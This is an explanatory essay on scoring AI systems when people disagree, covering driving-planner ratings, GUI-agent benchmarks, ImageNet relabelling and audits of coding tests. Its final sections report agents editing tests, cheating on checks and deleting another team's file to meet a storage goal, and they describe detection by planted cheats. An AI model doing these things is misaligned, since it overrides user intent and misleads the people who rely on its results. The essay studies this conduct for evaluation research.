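Collecting more labels helps when disagreement between annotators is noise. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. But if 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, more labels only make it more certain that the majority wants short answers. A chatbot trained on the majority label would still give 40% of users an answer they don't want.

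Another response to noise is to discard pairs that annotators disagree on. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to obtain the individual labels to study those pairs. Discarding such pairs removes some careless labels but also the evidence of differing preferences.

*TASTE* recorded researchers explaining their choices to each other, which provides some of the most direct evidence on this dispute. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. These cases, about a third of the total, support the noise view because more careful reading or more information would have removed the disagreement.

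In 21% of cases, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A majority vote would hide this real difference in values. In another 23%, the disagreement came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. These questions have right answers, but none of the researchers knew them, and asking ten more people might not have helped if they all relied on the same published results.

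The evidence from chatbot preferences more strongly suggests that disagreement carries information rather than just error. When some annotators significantly prefer one response and others significantly prefer the other, the split is hard to explain as slips, and people can reasonably want different lengths and formats. But nobody can say what share of these disagreements would disappear on a second reading unless the same annotators are asked twice.

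Keeping information about disagreement also affects how researchers use model judges. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree. In an existing chatbot test, this penalised some systems for refusing an unsafe request and others for asking what an unclear request meant. Developers may have chosen both behaviours because users want different things.

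The researchers propose finding these divided cases and removing them from the test. That prevents unfair penalties but leaves only requests on which people mostly agree. *TASTE* has a similar limit. Its 92 pairs are those on which a researcher had a strong and confident preference, so it leaves out the close decisions that researchers often face.

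## Tests of scoring against a set of acceptable behaviours

To keep test cases on which people disagree, researchers have to score systems against more than one answer. They can do this in three main ways. They can list several correct answers and accept any of them. They can have people rate several alternatives, good and bad, and give a system the rating of the alternative it comes closest to. Or they can collect many people's answers and score the system against the full distribution.

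### Three rated paths per scene

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter, from the driverless taxi company Waymo. Rule-based scores like NAVSIM's work badly in these situations because they need the exact position of every obstacle and penalise a car for leaving the road even to avoid a crash. Xu and colleagues instead propose the Rater Feedback Score, which uses ratings.

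For each test scene, raters pick the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters choose three of these. At least one must be good, and the others should show different behaviour, which may be worse.

They then score each path from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. In every scene, the best path scores at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

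Under these deductions, a path with a near miss and no other fault scores 8, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and then drives too slowly. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults, so the worst paths score lower. The raters also see what the other road users did next, which a planner can't know. A path that looked sensible at the time may lose points because a pedestrian stepped out two seconds later.

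A planner's path will never coincide exactly with a rated one, so each rated path has a tolerance zone around it. The score uses the car's position after three seconds and after five:

| | To either side | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| After 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These distances apply if the rated path starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster. Below 1.4 metres per second they are half as large, and between the two speeds they increase steadily. At 5 metres per second, for example, they are 69% of their full size.

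The formula is

score = rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

where r is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction the ratio is larger. Inside the zone, r is at most 1, so the plan gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls quickly. A plan at 1.1 times the tolerance from a path rated 8 gets 8 × 0.1^0.1, or about 6.4. At 1.5 times the tolerance the formula gives 2.5, but there is a floor of 4, so the plan gets 4. For a path rated 8, the floor takes over at 1.3 times the tolerance. Three seconds ahead at full speed, that is the difference between being 1 metre and 1.3 metres to the side.

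Xu and colleagues compare the plan with all three rated paths, keep the highest result, average over the two times and then apply the floor. The public competition's rules, in Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, use the nearest rated path instead of the most favourable one and apply the floor only to plans outside every zone. A plan that follows a path rated 2 gets 2 under the competition's rules but 4 under the paper's. The final result is an average over 11 kinds of scene, such as construction sites and encounters with cyclists.

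### What the floor hides

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, all three rated paths turn left and the planner turns right, so it gets a 4. In another, the rated paths either stay in the lane or change lanes, and the planner gets a 4 for driving fast through the space between them. A safe manoeuvre that the raters hadn't included would also get a 4, as would a plan to drive into a pedestrian. A score of 4 therefore shows only that a plan is unlike the paths the raters approved of. A mismatch with a single demonstrator has the same limitation.

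The average doesn't show how often this happens. One planner with an average of 8 may have scored 8 in every scene, while another may have scored 10 in two thirds of the scenes and 4 in the rest. If the second planner's plans in that last third led to crashes and scored 0, its average would drop to 6.7.

Waymo made the tolerance zone long because it is hard to judge distances from camera images, but a long zone can also give a bad plan a high score. Suppose the path rated 10 stops the car 3 metres short of a person in the road. A plan that stops 5 metres further on would hit the person, but it is still within the 7.2-metre tolerance at five seconds. If it was also within 4 metres at three seconds, it can earn full marks.

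*MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) shows how high a planner can score without driving well. In one test, the planner received blank images, so its only information was the car's recent motion and whether the route went left, right or straight on. It scored 7.34, the same as with real images, while Waymo's baseline, which used real images, scored 7.53. In scenes with special vehicles, such as ambulances, the planner with blank images scored 7.58 and the baseline scored 7.46.

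These scenes are supposed to be the hardest Waymo could find in millions of miles of driving. Part of the explanation may be that raters are told to choose, as the decisive moment, a frame in which the car has already begun to react. A planner given the car's recent speed may therefore be able to detect that it is braking. Whatever the cause, a score of 7.3 is not evidence that a planner has detected the ambulance.

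### Does the score pick better planners?

Xu and colleagues compared the Rater Feedback Score with displacement error for 19 competition entries and found only a mild relationship. The planner WayNet had one of the smallest displacement errors but a lower Rater Feedback Score than most, while HMVLM showed the reverse pattern. Both measures rely on the raters, because displacement error in this competition is the distance from the top-rated path. The study therefore compares scoring against one good path with scoring against three rated paths with a tolerance.

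A later table gives a more detailed picture. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, list both figures for 13 systems, including their own. The rank correlation between low displacement error and high ratings is about 0.70, and the same five systems lead on both. But the next seven are in almost exactly the opposite order:

| System | Rater Feedback Score | Displacement error over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
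| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 |
| HMVLM | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| DrivoR | 7.71 | 3.07 |
| dVLM-AD | 7.63 | 3.02 |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.53 | 3.02 |
| DrivePI | 7.52 | 2.91 |

*SUV* (2026) explains such reversals by pointing out that a scene can have several reasonable paths. That is plausible, but the reversals alone don't show which score is right.

The best evidence for the ratings comes from a simulation. In its supplement, *WOD-E2E* (2026), the conference version of the paper, simulates a car following each rated path while other road users react to it, then ranks the paths by collisions, progress, leaving the road and similar measures. The Rater Feedback Score picked the same best path as the simulation 82% of the time, compared with 51% for displacement error and an expected 33% for guessing among three paths.

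This supports the raters' judgement but not the rest of the method. The raters had scored every path in the experiment, so the tolerance zone and the decay formula were hardly used. A planner's own path usually lies some distance from all three scored paths. The simulation also evaluated the paths with the kind of rules that the same supplement criticises for misjudging emergencies.

Developers can also train on the score. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained a planner to imitate recorded drives, and it scored 7.91 on the test. They then trained it on fewer than 500 rated scenes with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. Its score rose to 7.99, which won first place in the 2025 competition. Xu and colleagues contrast this with AutoVLA, which used displacement error as its reward and reached only 7.56. But the two systems also had different training data,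 and Poutine was already far ahead before it was trained on the ratings.

A gain of 0.08 is also close to what chance can produce. When Li and colleagues trained the same planner twice, changing only the random seed, the two versions scored 7.94 and 8.00. Training on the score therefore probably has a real but small direct benefit, and part of it may come from learning the shape of the tolerance zones.

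### Several right actions on a screen

For computer agents, the simplest remedy is to list more than one correct action per step. If a user can save a file from the menu or with a keyboard shortcut, the list can include both. *OpenCUA* (2025) introduced AgentNetBench, a test for desktop computers that takes this approach. The test is drawn from the paper's collection of recorded tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, which average 18.6 steps each.

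The recordings needed checking as well as extending. The collection did not impose the usual requirement that demonstrations be flawless, so that agents could learn how people notice and correct mistakes. A language model was used to find the wrong and redundant steps, which a list that simply pooled people's actions would have included as correct.

*OpenCUA* presents AgentNetBench as an efficient approximation to online results. In Yang and colleagues' data, matching a single action per step already separated strong agents from weak ones but failed to rank agents with similar scores correctly, so the test for a longer list of acceptable actions is whether it can rank such agents correctly.

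Even a complete list of acceptable actions would not remove the usual limitation of offline tests, because an agent that gets credit for a valid alternative never has to continue from the screen that action would have opened.

*ElderBench* goes further by accepting any route through its graph of recorded demonstrations. Software built the graph for each of the 119 offline tasks by finding screens that appear in more than one recording and joining the recordings there. An agent may tap up to 50 pixels from the recorded position and word its text slightly differently. At the final screen, it must also declare that it has finished.

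Joining the recordings where they share a screen lets a few of them cover many routes. If two recordings meet at three screens, they divide the task into four stretches with two options each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 accepted routes. But two screens can look alike when something not shown on them differs. Suppose one annotator had already entered the pickup address for a taxi and the other had not. An agent that switched from the second annotator's route to the first's at that point could reach the end of the graph without ever entering the address.

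Small gaps in the graph can also cause many failures. If an agent always acts acceptably and each of its actions has a 95% chance of being in the graph, it would complete only 60% of ten-step tasks.

*ElderBench* also has 130 online tasks, on which agents did much better. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 99 of them, more than any other agent, but only 19 of the 119 offline tasks. UI-Venus-1.5 led offline with 37 and finished 66 online. Across the nine agents tested, the rank correlation between online and offline results is about 0.45. These differences can't be attributed to the graphs alone, because the offline tasks involve different apps, including payment and travel, and may be harder. *ElderBench* mentions both explanations. Running the same tasks online and offline would separate the two effects.

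The requests in this test can also be ambiguous. They come from interviews with 28 people aged 59 to 84, who often described a problem instead of giving a command. "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it" might call for a higher volume, a different ringtone or a call on speakerphone. The set of acceptable actions depends on what the person meant, but the recordings show only how the annotators understood the request. When the researchers rewrote 100 requests as clear commands, one agent's successes rose from 37 to 61.

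### Relabelling ImageNet

Image recognition offers a precedent for what happens to a field's results when it accepts more answers as correct. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each with a single label from a list of 1,000 categories. For years, researchers measured progress by how often a model's first guess matched that label. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor still had only one label, so a model that named another object in the picture was marked wrong.

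In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the images used in testing. A varied group of models proposed labels, and people decided which ones fitted each image. A model's guess counted as right if it matched any of the accepted labels.

By this standard, recent models had improved substantially less than they had when scored against the original labels. Part of the apparent progress presumably came from learning which of several correct labels ImageNet's makers tended to choose. Yang and colleagues describe the same danger for phone agents.

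The original labels also scored poorly when Beyer and colleagues treated them as a model's guesses. The best models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. A test that used the original labels as its standard could not have shown this, because they would have scored 100% by definition. Beyer and colleagues still concluded that ImageNet remained a useful test once it had the new labels.

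### Scoring against a panel's answers

Medical educators faced disagreement among experts long before anyone tested language models. In a script concordance test, a student reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then receives one more piece of information. For example, the student might read about a patient with chest pain and a possible blood clot in the lung, then learn that the patient recently took a long flight. The student rates how this changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

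A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions. Their most common answer earns one point, and any other answer earns a fraction:

credit = number of panellists who gave the answer / number who gave the most common answer

If six of ten doctors choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, these answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.17. On a single question, this credit is the expected agreement with a random panellist divided by the agreement ceiling. It therefore cures one defect of an agreement score, since a perfect result becomes possible. But it still rewards popularity, as the earlier example shows, in which demonstrators choose the acceptable actions A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and D is a mistake:

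| Who is choosing | Agreement with one demonstrator | Panel credit | Any acceptable action counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A 90% of the time, D 10% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A second competent person | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Always C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Giving credit for agreement with a panel does not change the ranking, so the system that errs one time in ten still scores higher than the competent person. Only scoring against a list of acceptable actions ranks that system last.

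Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, objected more specifically that the method treats all disagreement on the panel as legitimate, although some of it must be error. If half the panel thinks the new fact makes a diagnosis more likely and half thinks it makes it less likely, both answers earn full marks, even though they can't both be right.

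They also found that students could gain by avoiding the ends of the scale. A hypothetical student who answered 0, the midpoint, to every question would have outscored most of the real students who used the scale as intended. This is because panels spread their answers around the middle, so a cautious answer usually earns some credit.

In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models 750 questions of this kind. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68%. The models did about as well as medical students or better, but worse than senior trainees and specialists. They also chose −2 and +2 too often, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

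Overconfidence may well explain the gap, but Lineberry and colleagues' result suggests another explanation. A model could get the direction of each answer right and still lose points for using stronger ratings on the scale than the doctors do. Scoring only the direction of each answer would show how much of the gap remains. The models are also more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

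Other researchers ask systems to predict how annotators' labels vary. In the 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a shared task in which research teams compete on the same data, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues used four collections of texts, on subjects such as irony and sarcasm, in which several annotators had labelled each text. In one part of the task, a system predicts what share of annotators will choose each label, and in the other it predicts each annotator's label.

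For some of the collections, the score in the first part is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. If three of five annotators call a remark ironic and the system predicts 80%, it is off by 0.2 on each of the two labels, for a distance of 0.4. Small panels limit how well a system can do on this score too. If 60% of all people would call the remark ironic, a system that predicts exactly 60% still has an average distance of 0.33 from the answers of five random annotators.

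Such a score suits a system meant to find where people disagree, for example one that flags comments for a second moderator. It is a poor measure of a system that has to act. Predicting that 60% of drivers would go left and 40% right doesn't determine which way the car should go, and the prediction is equally accurate whether the 40% had found a good alternative or were making a mistake.

### Objections to wider standards

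A list of acceptable choices is never complete, a complaint Keskar and colleagues make about Waymo's three paths. But the number of good paths varies: three are too few for some situations, while in others the raters may struggle to find a second good one. In 7,265 of the scenes that Rao and colleagues searched for alternatives, they found none that passed all the checks.

An incomplete list is still better than a single answer, because each added choice can only bring the score closer to the true share of acceptable choices, as long as the choice really is acceptable. Evaluators can also extend the list as they go by having people judge only the choices not yet on it. If an agent matches the list at 800 of 1,000 steps, people need to judge only the other 200, and the choices they accept join the list for the next agent. The first system with an unusual style needs the most new judgements,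 and its score will be furthest below the true share if evaluators skip them.

Who decides what belongs in the set also matters. Xu and colleagues do not report how closely two raters would agree on a path. Using several raters reduces careless errors, but a majority vote also excludes choices that a minority has good reason to accept. If 30% of competent drivers would approve a path, a majority of three chosen at random would approve it only 22% of the time. Requiring a majority might be reasonable for a test of safety, while a test of writing style might accept anything that at least one rater approves. Asking people to mark every answer they find reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, at least avoids treating an answer as rejected only because the rater had to pick a single one.

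Adding more raters doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share. A set that people write in advance also leaves out any good choice that none of them thought of. Professionals asked to list the good moves in a Go position would presumably have left out some of AlphaGo Zero's best ones. Raters who judge a move after seeing it are more likely to recognise its merits, especially if they can also see where it leads, though their opinion matters less when the result can be checked directly.

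The last objection is that if a standard accepts many behaviours, good systems end up with scores too close to distinguish. Waymo's test already shows signs of this. In May 2026 the highest score in Li and colleagues' table was 8.05, and in October *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still listed a system with 7.84 among the ten best published. That 0.2-point range is only about four times the difference between Li and colleagues' two training runs. Rowe and colleagues report that the path the car actually took scores only 8.13 on the validation scenes, and that an early version of their planner scored 8.12.

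Giving the leading planners the same score would be defensible if that score were close to 10, since systems that always choose acceptably differ only in matters of taste. At 8, they are still losing points in many scenes, and the floor makes it impossible to tell whether they lose them through dangerous driving or through good driving that nobody rated. It would take little work to find out by publishing how often each planner hits the floor and having raters look at a sample of those plans.

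## Audits of scoring by outcome

When a program can check the result of a task, evaluators don't need to list the acceptable routes to it. SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each is based on a fault that somebody reported and a developer repaired with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The agent gets the report and the code from before the repair, and writes its own patch. The evaluators then run tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these fail on the faulty code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others already pass and should still do so. The agent gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

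OSWorld-Verified, a collection of desktop tasks, uses scripts to check the final state of the computer, as AndroidWorld does for phones. Neither test compares the agent's steps with a demonstrator's, so an agent can earn full credit by a different route. An outcome score can even reward an agent for beating the demonstrator. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a test based on 48 published computer science papers. The code for each paper's main contribution was deleted, and agents had to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48.

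Whoever writes an outcome checker usually has a particular solution in mind. The tests in SWE-bench Verified came with the developer's own fix, so they can depend on arbitrary choices the developer made. An agent that chooses differently may then fail because its solution differs from the developer's, as it would in an agreement test.

### Good work that fails the check

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, measured how often the scripts in OSWorld-Verified reject a finished task. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 tasks, and the scripts passed it on 55.9%. Two researchers who work on computer-use agents then reviewed the roughly 159 failures. One judged that 37 were successes, the other 35, and they agreed on 34. If we count only those 34, about one in five recorded failures was a success, and the agent's true success rate was about 65%.

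In one task, the agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua, in China, and rename the file after the mountain. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg", "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", but the agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". In another, the agent had to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It put the new column in D, but the script checked only C. In a third, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean, as asked, but the script failed it because it typed commands instead of using the menus.

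The file name is acceptable. The column is more debatable, because most people who ask for another column don't want an empty one in front of it. Cui and colleagues also had an interest in the result. They were developing an AI verifier that inspects the computer itself, and the corrected labels raised its precision (the share of the runs it passes that are real successes) from 79% to 94%. The two reviewers disagreed on only four runs, so they were probably not careless, but two people from the same field could share a lenient standard.

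Measured against the corrected labels, the verifier judged 92.9% of the runs correctly and the scripts about 91%, but they made different kinds of error. Cui and colleagues checked every run that the scripts had passed and found no false passes, whereas about 6% of the runs that the verifier passed were failures. The verifier's main advantage is that it can judge tasks that have no script.

The researchers also corrected the labels for a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Their precision and recall figures imply that its success rate rose from 22% to roughly 30%. The stronger agent still ranked first, as expected given the initial gap of more than 30 points. But wrongly rejected runs made up about a fifth of the stronger agent's failures, compared with about a tenth of the weaker one's. As agents improve, a larger share of their remaining failures may be the checker's errors.

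By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they found. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

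| What the engineers found | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that require particular details of the original repair | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests of something the problem description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 56 | 40.6% |

One problem concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs and was ignoring some information in the code. The developer who repaired it created a function called get_annotation, which the tests load by name but the problem description never mentions. If an agent repairs the tool correctly but gives the function another name, the tests will stop with an error before checking whether the tool works. In another problem, the original patch repaired three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

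These problems had already been through a review meant to catch such faults. In 2024, three experts examined each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

An agent can still pass a narrow test if it remembers the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called edit_only, which the problem description doesn't mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software introduced that setting. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best models had gained in half a year. To the extent that memory explains them, the points measure recall of the demonstrator's solution. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, carries the label "Flawed".

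The 59.4% fault rate applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole test, and there may be more among the 362 that the engineers did not review. These figures don't measure how many good patches failed. A narrow test does not reject a good patch that happens to use the expected name, and many of the patches that fail such a test are wrong anyway.

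METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at patches instead. It asked maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share of problems affected could be as high as 19%, and the maintainers may have refused some working patches for their style. Still, the result suggests that far fewer good patches fail than a reader might infer from OpenAI's figure.

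OpenAI's audit counts the reviewed problems that have faulty tests, but it doesn't include new scores for the models, so it can't show whether their ranking would change. Correcting the tests could change a ranking. Suppose one agent solves 80% of problems, but a fifth of its good patches fail the tests because it names things unusually. Another agent solves 70%, and only one in twenty of its good patches fails. The first agent scores 64% and the second 66.5%, so the worse agent ranks higher.

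### Work that passes and that a maintainer would refuse

A test can also pass bad work, because it covers only the behaviour its author thought to check. METR's main study measured how often maintainers would reject patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they either accepted it or asked for changes.

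The maintainers accepted the models' patches at rates between a third and a half of the models' test scores. METR had also included 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rates were about 24 points below the test scores, and the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

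The adjustment favors the models. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, METR reports 34/68 = 50%. That equals the share of good patches only if the maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accept one bad patch in ten, and all the human patches were good, the share of good patches is (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or about 41%. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is also uncertain, since 47 patches give a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%.

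Some of the rejected patches had passed the tests even though they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others because the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Those patches solved the reported problem, and whether they count as failures depends on what the score is for. A user who wants a bug fixed quickly may not care about conventions, but a maintainer does because they have to maintain the code for years.

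METR scored the same models by tests and by maintainer review, so its results can help compare them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude 4 Opus had 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly more from Opus. Much of Opus's improvement came from patches that now passed the tests but fell short on code quality. GPT-5, which had 61 passing patches, wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models. Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates. This trend is weak evidence because it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only the models that were the best available at release.

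The maintainers' review was harsher than a normal one in that the agents had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work. The gap may still help explain METR's 2025 finding that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

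### FrontierCode

Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, built a test around whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch, meaning add it to the project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of well-known projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. The other criteria carry weights and add up to the score.

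Several of the methods address the faults that the audits found. When an agent chooses a different function name, a language model adapts the tests to it, so that they check what the function does. A limit on which files an agent may change, and by how much, catches patches that change unrelated code. If the agent writes its own tests, the evaluators run them on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. Each author must also try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and write a good solution unlike the expected one and check that it passes.

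Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on other tests, but it isn't clear which errors or which tests the figure covers. They give it once for false passes compared with SWE-bench Pro, a newer relative of SWE-bench Verified, and once for errors of both kinds compared with leading tests in general.

One example shows how strict a blocker can be. The task was to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly to the same place. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its output, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch.

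Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and a new emphasis on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models Cognition compares. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so the stricter standard may not have caused SWE-2's fall.

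### Whether this brings back one person's judgement

Scoring by outcome also depends to some extent on one person's judgment. The maintainer who writes a FrontierCode task defines what "mergeable" means for that project, and another maintainer might have accepted the mixed warning. The best available evidence, METR's human patches, suggests that maintainers differ a good deal. Someone on the project had accepted each of the 47 patches, but the reviewers refused about a third. Most of these refusals were probably close calls, since the reviewers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Standards may also have changed since the projects accepted the patches.

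Unlike an agreement score, a list of criteria can accept solutions that its author never thought of, and FrontierCode's list must be shown to accept at least one. A second difference is that the maintainer's approval is part of the outcome. If the maintainer refuses a patch, the change does not get into the project, however well the code works. When a doctor's diagnosis is the standard, the doctor's decision does not change which disease the patient has.

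The maintainers also don't treat the original developer's work as correct. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project adopted, up from 60% in the first version. Some of these differences presumably come from the task design, but reviewers also kept finding unusual cases that the adopted code handled badly. In one project, an AI agent that Cognition used for auditing found a security hole in the adopted code. An agent scored by its similarity to that code would have earned credit for reproducing the hole.

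Adding blockers makes a good patch more likely to fail, because it has to satisfy every blocker as written. Suppose a good patch has a 2% chance of breaking each blocker, for instance because the wording is too narrow. It would pass all ten blockers 82% of the time, but all fourteen only 75% of the time. Cognition's reviews should keep such errors rare. Outsiders can't easily check, since the company keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, and Epoch AI's page on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, is marked "Not enough info".

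A second maintainer from the same project could grade a sample of the patches, which would show how much of a score depends on who wrote the criteria. If both maintainers rank the models in the same order, the choice of maintainer matters little for comparing them.

### What the final state leaves out

A script that inspects the final state checks only what its author specified. In one scenario from a recent set of safety tests, the task is to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A checker that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

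Users report many such side effects. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a language model classed 622 of them (17.2%) as reports of destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection leaves out runs where nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often agents do damage. It does show that the problem also occurs outside artificial tests.

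An agent can also reach the required state by improper means. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, for example by editing the tests instead of repairing the code. Agents are more tempted to do this when they know what the checker will accept. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anybody else's work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% of runs by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

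Such differences could distort a ranking by outcome. If one agent finishes 60% of its tasks honestly and another finishes 50% honestly and a further 15% by cheating, the second scores higher. The evaluator has to detect the cheating to correct the score, and Efroni warns that both people and language models can be unreliable at this. His solution is to plant opportunities to cheat, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts how often the agent uses the planted cheats, but the agent may also find one that nobody planted.

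Scoring by outcome also ignores how an agent reached the result. Two agents that book the right flight get the same score, even if one of them read through the user's private messages on the way. Comparing their steps with a demonstrator's would expose that detour, because few people would book a flight that way, but it would also penalise harmless detours. A more selective approach is to score the result and add specific prohibitions, as FrontierCode does with its limits on which files an agent may change. An incomplete list of prohibitions lets bad routes through, which is the opposite of the problem with an incomplete list of acceptable actions.

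### When the outcome comes late or never

Some outcomes are too rare to count. If a serious accident happens once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs will usually contain none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without an accident. Other outcomes come years later or never, as with the surgeons' plans and research proposals in earlier sections.

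Some effects of a software change also appear late. The objection to the mixed warning was a prediction that the code would cause trouble the next time somebody changed it. Nobody running a benchmark can wait to see whether that happens, so FrontierCode uses the maintainer's expectation instead.

Evaluators in this position often use a rubric, a list of separate criteria, usually with a weight for each. Several people can contribute to a rubric. In FrontierCode, the maintainer writes it, and an experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher review it. The maintainer also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the rubric ranks them correctly. In GDPval, a test that OpenAI describes as a model for future work, experts in each field write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach expensive but increasingly necessary.

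How well experts agree seems to depend on what they have to judge. Cui and colleagues' two reviewers judged whether an agent had finished a defined task, and they agreed on about 97% of the runs they both checked. METR's maintainers judged whether a patch was good enough, and they accepted 68% of the patches that their projects had accepted before. In a study described in an earlier section, AI safety researchers scored research proposals on a five-point scale, and two researchers preferred the same proposal only about half the time. These studies measure agreement in different ways and in different fields, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they give a reason to break a broad question about quality into narrower ones, such as whether a patch repairs every instance of a bug.

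Experts who agree on the grade for every criterion can still disagree about the total score. Suppose they all give one report 9 out of 10 for clarity and 5 for thoroughness, and another report 6 and 9. If clarity counts for 70% of the score, the first report wins by 7.8 to 6.9. If thoroughness counts for 70%, the second wins by 8.1 to 6.2. Evaluators can publish the grades for each criterion along with the total, so readers who care more about thoroughness can work out their own ranking.
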